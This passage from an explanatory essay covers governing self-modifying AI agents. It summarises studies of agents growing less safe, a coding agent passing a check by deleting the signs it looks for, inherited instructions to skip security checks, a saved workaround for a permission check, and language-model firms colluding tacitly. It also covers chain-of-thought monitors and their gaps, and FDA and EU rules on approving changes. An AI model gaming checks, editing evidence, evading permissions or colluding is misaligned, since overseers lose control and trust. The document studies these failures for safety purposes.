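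Each repair needed few resources, and the researchers tried it once. If every later round of self-modification did as much damage as the first and was followed by the same repair, the remaining loss for the weights would level off at about 1.7 percentage points, while the agent with a memory would refuse nothing by the third round. Nobody knows whether damage and repair repeat this way. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites another survey's finding that there is little evidence on what happens when a system resumes changing itself after a repair.

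The damage can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds. It then gave an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and came to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. An overseer relying on the trend would have had almost no warning, whereas a fixed limit on refunds would have worked from the first round.

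### Self-modifying agents and fixed copies

Before-and-after comparisons leave open whether the agent would have failed a particular test anyway. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested self-modifying agents alongside fixed ones built on the same models. The agents acted as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to the user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, an agent first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could revise its instructions, memory procedures or tools. Das and colleagues then switched off self-modification and gave the agent five safety tests.

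Across three language models and 720 final tests, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed agents. They also had more safety failures, with 1,105 in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 in the same number of attempts (24%) for the fixed agents. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only on request, so later tasks that used the tool could expose them.

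Das and colleagues searched for failures, so these rates don't describe everyday use. A program rewrote each test up to five times to find a version in which the self-modifying agent failed and the fixed one stayed safe. In the 720 tests this search produced, the self-modifying agents failed 316 times and the fixed agents never did, but the zero is mostly a result of how the tests were selected. The 3,435 attempts give a fairer comparison because they include the versions the search discarded. Even there, the search may have exaggerated the difference, because it was designed to find failures by the self-modifying agents.

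Self-modification may also have helped in some attempts. Both agents failed in 591 attempts, only the self-modifying agent failed in 514, and only the fixed agent failed in 242. Some of the 242 may be due to chance, since the same agent can behave differently on the same task, but self-modification probably prevented some failures as well as causing others.

For one of the models, Das and colleagues also analysed the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting, and the results bear on the argument for regulation from inside. The fixed agents resolved 72.2% of the risks that came up in their reasoning, while the self-modifying agents resolved only 53.4%. Das and colleagues then built an outside monitor to read this reasoning, which stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The agents had the same reasoning available and went ahead anyway, so they lacked a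 regulator that would act on it.

The monitor stopped about 90% of harmful outputs when an agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the agent's reasoning about it looks harmless, so overseers need to inspect the tools too. The monitor is also useful only as long as the agent's written reasoning reflects what it is doing, and Google's accidental penalty showed that training can undermine this.

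### Test scores in place of proof

The agents in these experiments changed themselves while doing other work, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's task was to modify itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged changes by test scores instead of the proofs the original Gödel machine required, because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial.

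The process began with one simple coding agent in an archive. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive studied the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The resulting agent took a set of coding tests and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few descendants were more likely to be chosen next, but any agent could be chosen, since a mediocre one might lead to a better one.

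The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language model did not change, so the gains came from the code around it, such as better editing tools and a step for reviewing solutions. The process also did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the agents were getting better at improving agents.

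The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced an example of Goodhart's law. One agent did well on a check for a fault by removing the signs used to detect it, without fixing the fault. Preventing a system from changing a check is therefore not enough if the system can edit the evidence the check uses.

Later systems have changed what a score measures and how much of the process is open to revision. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's potential for further improvement from its whole line of descendants, because the agent's own score may be a poor guide to that potential. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools while working on a task.

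In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit the procedure that produces new agents, which had been fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents developed a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Procedures that evolved on paper review and robot reward design also helped produce better agents for grading mathematics. The scoring stayed fixed, and the method of choosing parent agents was also fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues note that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

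In an experiment described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Roesner and Kohno gave hyperagents some contaminated test tasks that rewarded skipping a standard security check on web connections. The part of the system that writes improvements added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The clean tests evidently gave no feedback about this fault. The feedback loop needed either a test for insecure connections or a rule preventing updates from removing the check.

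### What has to stay out of reach

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend separating the power to propose a change from the power to approve it. Approval of changes to evaluators or update procedures, they argue, must stay with an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. Together with the experiments above, this suggests that a self-modifying system should not be able to alter four parts of the loop:

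- The standard must be out of reach, including the tests and the limits that trigger an alarm.
- So must the evidence, which means the logs, the records of what actually happened and any signs that a checker looks for. The agent that gamed its check needed only this.
- The system should not control approval or its own permissions, since an agent that can widen its permissions may be able to reach everything else on this list.
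- The means of stopping the system and restoring an earlier version need the same protection, because a loop can go wrong even when its sensor works. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's coding ability rose and then collapsed during training, sometimes almost to zero, although the test of its answers was reliable.

Restoring an earlier version of a system does not always undo a harmful change. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. If a later model trains on work done with that skill, deleting the skill will not remove the behavior from the model. Overseers therefore need a record of which skills and training data each later system used, and the agent must not be able to edit that record.

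An agent may rewrite everything else, including its tools, memory, plans and even its methods of improvement, provided that each lasting change passes a check it does not control. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed upper level limits how far the levels below can improve, and that adding another level on top only moves the limit upwards. They see this as a reason to make the improvement procedure editable. But such a limit is useful to a regulator, because it stops the system from improving its score by changing what the score means.

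### Revising the standard from outside

A standard that nobody can revise would be dangerous too, because a fixed judge repeats its mistakes. In an example from Gong and colleagues, one proposed update leads to harmful actions in 10% of cases and another in 30%. A judge that looks only at task scores will choose the second every time if it scores better. Chen and colleagues warn of a subtler failure, in which a loop works accurately and honestly towards a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. The loop can't detect this with its own criteria, so somebody outside it has to.

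An outer loop may therefore revise the standard, as long as the system being judged does not control the revision. In a modest example, when Meituan changes its customer-service policies, it builds a new test from them and freezes it before any candidate model takes it, so the model has to adapt to the policy and cannot change it.

A new test makes it harder to tell whether the system has improved. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the old tests and scoring saved versions of the system on both. Suppose the old version scored 80 on the old test and the new version scores 90 on the new one, which looks like progress. Running each version on both tests might give these scores:

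| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 94 |
| New version | 77 | 90 |

The new version does worse than the old one on both tests, and it seemed to improve only because the new test is easier. An overseer who had thrown away the old test and the old version could not have found this out.

The system can still suggest revisions, since it may have the best information about which tests are no longer informative. But the authority that approves a new standard should judge it by the old one, without having to rely on the system's account of what the change will do.

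It is difficult to keep a system out of the outer loop when it helps to build that loop. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, by May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. If that includes code for tests and monitors, a model can influence how it is evaluated even if it has no permission to edit those tests and monitors.

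## Rules alone, rules with enforcement, and change approved in advance

Researchers rarely test different ways of governing AI under the same conditions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches using language models that ran firms in a simulated market. The models faced either no rules, a written ban on collusion, or public rules backed by monitoring and fines. The ban brought no reliable improvement, while the enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

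### How two firms can collude without talking

Each market had two firms and two products, and a language model ran each firm. In every round, each model chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. It could see recent quantities, prices and profits, and it kept notes on its strategy, but it could not send messages to the other firm.

In the earlier study that the experiment replicates, one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the reverse costs. The price of each product was

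P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the number of units the two firms made between them. Two competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price would be about $63, and each firm would earn about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price would rise to $70 and each would earn $1,800. Neither has to propose this, because each can see from the record which product the other has left to it.

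Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for two signs of a divided market. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm splits its output between the products. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. They compared each figure with its value under competition:

excess = (observed value − competitive value) / competitive value

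In the example, concentration is about 0.54 under competition and 1 when each firm has a product to itself, an excess of 0.86. Each run's excesses determined its tier, from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| Tier | Excess specialisation above | Or excess concentration above | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
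| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

(Somewhat lower values also put a run in tier 3 or 4 if both are high. No run scored 0.)

The mean tier was 3.1 with no rules, 3.0 with the ban and 1.8 with enforcement. Each mean covers 90 runs, 15 for each of six line-ups of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six line-ups. If enforcement had no effect, all six means would move in the same direction only about once in 32 tries. The ban had mixed effects. Grok-4 Fast colluded less under it (from 3.2 to 2.4), but GPT-5 Mini colluded more (from 2.9 to 3.6).

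### The enforcement cycle

The researchers set out the enforced rules in a public file that nobody could change during a run. It listed every status a firm could have and every permitted move from one status to another. In each round:

- A simple program, with no language model in it, checked the market record for high concentration, high specialisation, firms that changed output in step, and outputs that stayed unusually similar.
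- If the signs crossed a limit, the program opened a case, and a second program applied the response that the file allowed. A firm in good standing received a warning, then fines, then a suspension.
- The second program recorded each step in a log that it could add to but not alter.
- Both firms received a notice with their own status, the other firm's status and instructions for getting back into good standing.

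Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A firm earned a credit for two rounds of improved conduct and could use it to lower its fine by one level.

The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In the example, a firm earns $356 more a round by dividing the market than by competing. A fine of 35% of its $1,800 profit is $630, so the firm does better by competing if it expects more than about a 56% chance of being fined. If the fine takes the whole profit, a 20% chance is enough.

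The threat alone did not keep firms compliant. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs, and 81 runs had at least one of these.

### A closed loop with a fixed target

The ban and the enforced rules were aimed at much the same conduct. The ban was an open loop: the models were told that someone might monitor their decisions, but nothing happened if they ignored it. Breaking the enforced rules had consequences, which made them a closed loop, with a fixed set-point. A prompt is also a poor stand-in for a law, because competition law comes with investigators, courts and fines. Defenders of fixed rules could therefore cite the most successful condition as support for their view.

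The experiment gives good evidence for feedback about compliance. It can't settle whether a regulator should also revise its own rules as it goes, because no run included one that did. The researchers acted as an outer feedback loop beforehand, trying several versions of the rules in pilot runs and freezing one before they collected the results. The firms also changed little about themselves, since they could rewrite their notes but had no access to their weights, the monitor or the log.

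The experiment's scoring of collusion probably also makes the enforced rules look more effective than they were. The monitor acted on concentration and specialisation, the same measures that determined the tier, and firms received notices to spread their output over both products. A firm could do that without competing. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would be $70, as high as in the divided market, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition. Yet the run would score tier 0. The monitor might still have flagged this, since it also checked for outputs that stayed too similar. Total profits did fall by 16% under enforcement, which suggests more competition, but fines account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

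### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Regulators of real products can rarely watch every round. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, under US law, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that retrains a device's AI model may therefore have to apply for permission again. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 2% of approved AI devices reported any update with new data.

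The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a way around this, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and can then make them without applying again. The agency introduced the idea in 2019, and Congress later gave it a basis in law. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan is optional and has three parts:

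- The description of modifications sets out each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous issue of the guidance, explains when a manufacturer must go back to the agency.

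| Change | New application? |
|---|---|
| The plan includes it, and the manufacturer follows the plan's methods and meets its performance targets | No |
| The plan includes it, but the manufacturer departs from the methods or misses the targets | In most cases |
| The plan does not include it | In most cases, if the change is significant |
| The manufacturer wants to change the plan | Generally yes |

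The manufacturer can adjust the device only within limits it cannot change. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that changes must follow the plan exactly. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

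Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are equivalent to an existing device. Another rule applies if the existing device has changed under its plan: the new device must be equivalent to the version FDA reviewed before those changes. Otherwise, a series of small changes that no regulator had examined could become the baseline for the next product.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears). The developers tested it on patients whose data was not used in the retraining, and also checked that it was no worse for particular groups of patients.

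Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the two studies probably counted differently.

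One barrier may be that manufacturers have to set their own limits. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, point out that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. They built a trial gate for retrained models and tested it on software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The gate sets a minimum sensitivity and also compares each new version with a fixed reference. The fixed reference matters because small losses add up. If each version could be 0.015 worse than the one before, sensitivity could fall by 0.15 over ten updates. One candidate scored 0.702, above the minimum of 0.66 but 0.021 below the reference, so the gate sent it to clinicians for review. But the gate then approved the next candidate, which scored 0.697, and that is hard to reconcile with its own rule.

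### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a similar exemption for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Three provisions deal with later changes:

- Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
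- Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.
- Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

Article 15(4) calls this last problem a feedback loop, meaning a harmful cycle rather than a means of control. For example, a lender that rejects everyone from one district never learns who would have repaid, so a system that retrains on the lender's records gets no evidence of its mistake.

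No one knows how these provisions work in practice, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit and recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Papers written before the change may give the old dates.

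*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act does not specify how much detail providers must give about predetermined changes. A plan as vague as "we will retrain the model to improve it" would defeat the purpose of approving changes in advance, but a provider that listed every dataset could change almost nothing.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, illustrates the difficulty with a hospital system that prioritizes emergency patients. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more older patients, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its decisions. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many clinicians disagree and want a new assessment. Ferrario would compare what the system is for, which requirements it has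 to meet and how well it meets them. The added constraints make it a new system by that test, unless the provider had planned for them.

Even a permitted update can cause trouble, because doctors learn from experience when to trust a system, and an update may make that experience out of date. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) therefore proposes that providers tell users only about changes that pass a set threshold of importance, since announcing every change would overwhelm them.

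### A gate for a credit agent

The law assumes that a provider can describe a change and test it. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tries to make this possible for self-modifying agents by letting them edit only their harness, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each change is then a readable edit that a bank supervisor can examine, along with its reason and test result. A gate tests every edit and records the result in a tamper-evident log before the edit can take effect.

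Akhtyamov tested the gate on simulated alerts. In each case a company owner's name had matched an official list, a news report or a list of politicians, and the agent had to flag or clear the case. At first it had to flag owners with at least 25% of the company. Then the authorities reinterpreted the rule by raising the threshold, excluding some kinds of match, or counting the effective stake, which multiplies the shares along a chain of companies. Someone with 60% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 24% in the second, so the agent should now clear a case it used to flag.

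All three changes left the agent raising too many false alarms. Analysts saw these because they reviewed every flagged case, but they checked only 5% of the cleared cases, so they rarely saw the ones the agent had wrongly cleared. An agent that learns only from the errors reviewers see can appear to improve by flagging fewer cases.

To prevent this, the gate tested each edit on past cases, relabelled under the new rule. The edit had to reduce the errors it was meant to fix by a statistically significant amount, and it could make at most 0.5% of previously correct decisions wrong. In one run, the first proposal was to ignore matches with the official list. This would have removed 287 false alarms and added four, but it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, so the gate rejected it.

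Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes. For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a check that accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors. The table shows the results on later cases when the authorities had stopped counting all news reports.

| Version of the agent | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 36.9% | 1.8% |
| Changes that reduced visible errors | 2.0% | 79.7% |
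| Changes that passed the gate | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Correct update, made at once | 2.0% | 1.8% |

A manager who looked only at false alarms could not have distinguished the last three. Across all the runs, the visible-error check allowed 550 changes, 309 of them harmful. In 49 runs, the agent ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

Akhtyamov also checked the 144 admitted changes on a second set of past cases that the gate had not used, and none increased errors. He calls this test "weak by construction". The two sets were alternate cases from the same stream, labelled by the same rule, so a change that passed on one would almost always pass on the other. The comparison in the table is better evidence because it uses cases from after the rule changed.

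When the past cases kept their old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. A person therefore has to write the new rule before the agent can adapt to it, and if the rule is wrong, the gate will enforce the mistake. The gate could also be too strict. In the hardest version of the effective-stake change, it rejected the correct repair 24 times, and the agent recovered in only five of ten runs, because random errors in the simulation made a large correct change look harmful. Raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 1% let the agent recover in all ten runs, and no harmful change got through.

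The simulation used a random search, rather than a language model, to choose edits from a fixed menu. The search could not study the gate's weaknesses or tamper with the log. The results are evidence that a good gate can separate helpful edits from harmful ones, but they do not show what happens when a capable system writes the edits.

### Changes that nobody listed

Akhtyamov had also put the right answer, a different ownership check, in the agent's library beforehand. No adjustment to a threshold or a type of match could reproduce the effective-stake rule, and when the agent was limited to such adjustments, the gate rejected all 1,890 of them. The agent recovered only when it could swap in the different check.

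Outside a simulation, the library of pre-approved changes may not include the one needed. The European Commission has proposed adding change control plans to EU medical device law. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome this but point out that a plan covers only foreseeable changes. Such a plan does not suit a diagnostic model that learns continuously, or an agent that consults a database that keeps changing.

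A plan can approve a class of changes rather than only listed ones, such as "retraining on new patients from the same type of scanner", together with a test that every new version must pass. This covers versions nobody has imagined, but the test must detect whatever might go wrong with any of them, which gets harder as the class grows. Ten optional edits that a manufacturer can combine freely give 1,024 possible versions, which is why FDA asks for an assessment of the changes together as well as one by one. An agent that writes its own instructions in ordinary language has far more options.

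It may not even be clear that a system has changed. The coding agent that became much more likely to write malicious code had only saved notes about its ordinary work, so a plan that covered retraining would not have applied to it. Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. In the US, bank supervisors' April 2026 guidance on the risks of financial models excludes agentic AI, according to Akhtyamov.

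Under both the US and EU approaches, an important change outside the plan usually has to wait for a new review. Waiting is safe only if the old version still works, and a model that stays the same can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. In the table above, the agent that made no changes raised false alarms in more than a third of the cases it should have cleared. In the same simulation, an engineer who installed the correct update after 2,000 cases allowed 455 extra errors, compared with 236 for the gated agent. The engineer did better than the agent in the hardest effective-stake runs, with 408 errors to the agent's 500. Both comparisons depend on the 2,000-case delay, which Akhtyamov assumed.

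The proposed EU reform would also create regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers and authorities could test adaptive devices together for a limited time. Freyer and colleagues see these as a way to study changes that do not fit a plan. But a sandbox cannot authorise a device for general use, so its lessons will help other manufacturers only if lawmakers use them to revise the rules.
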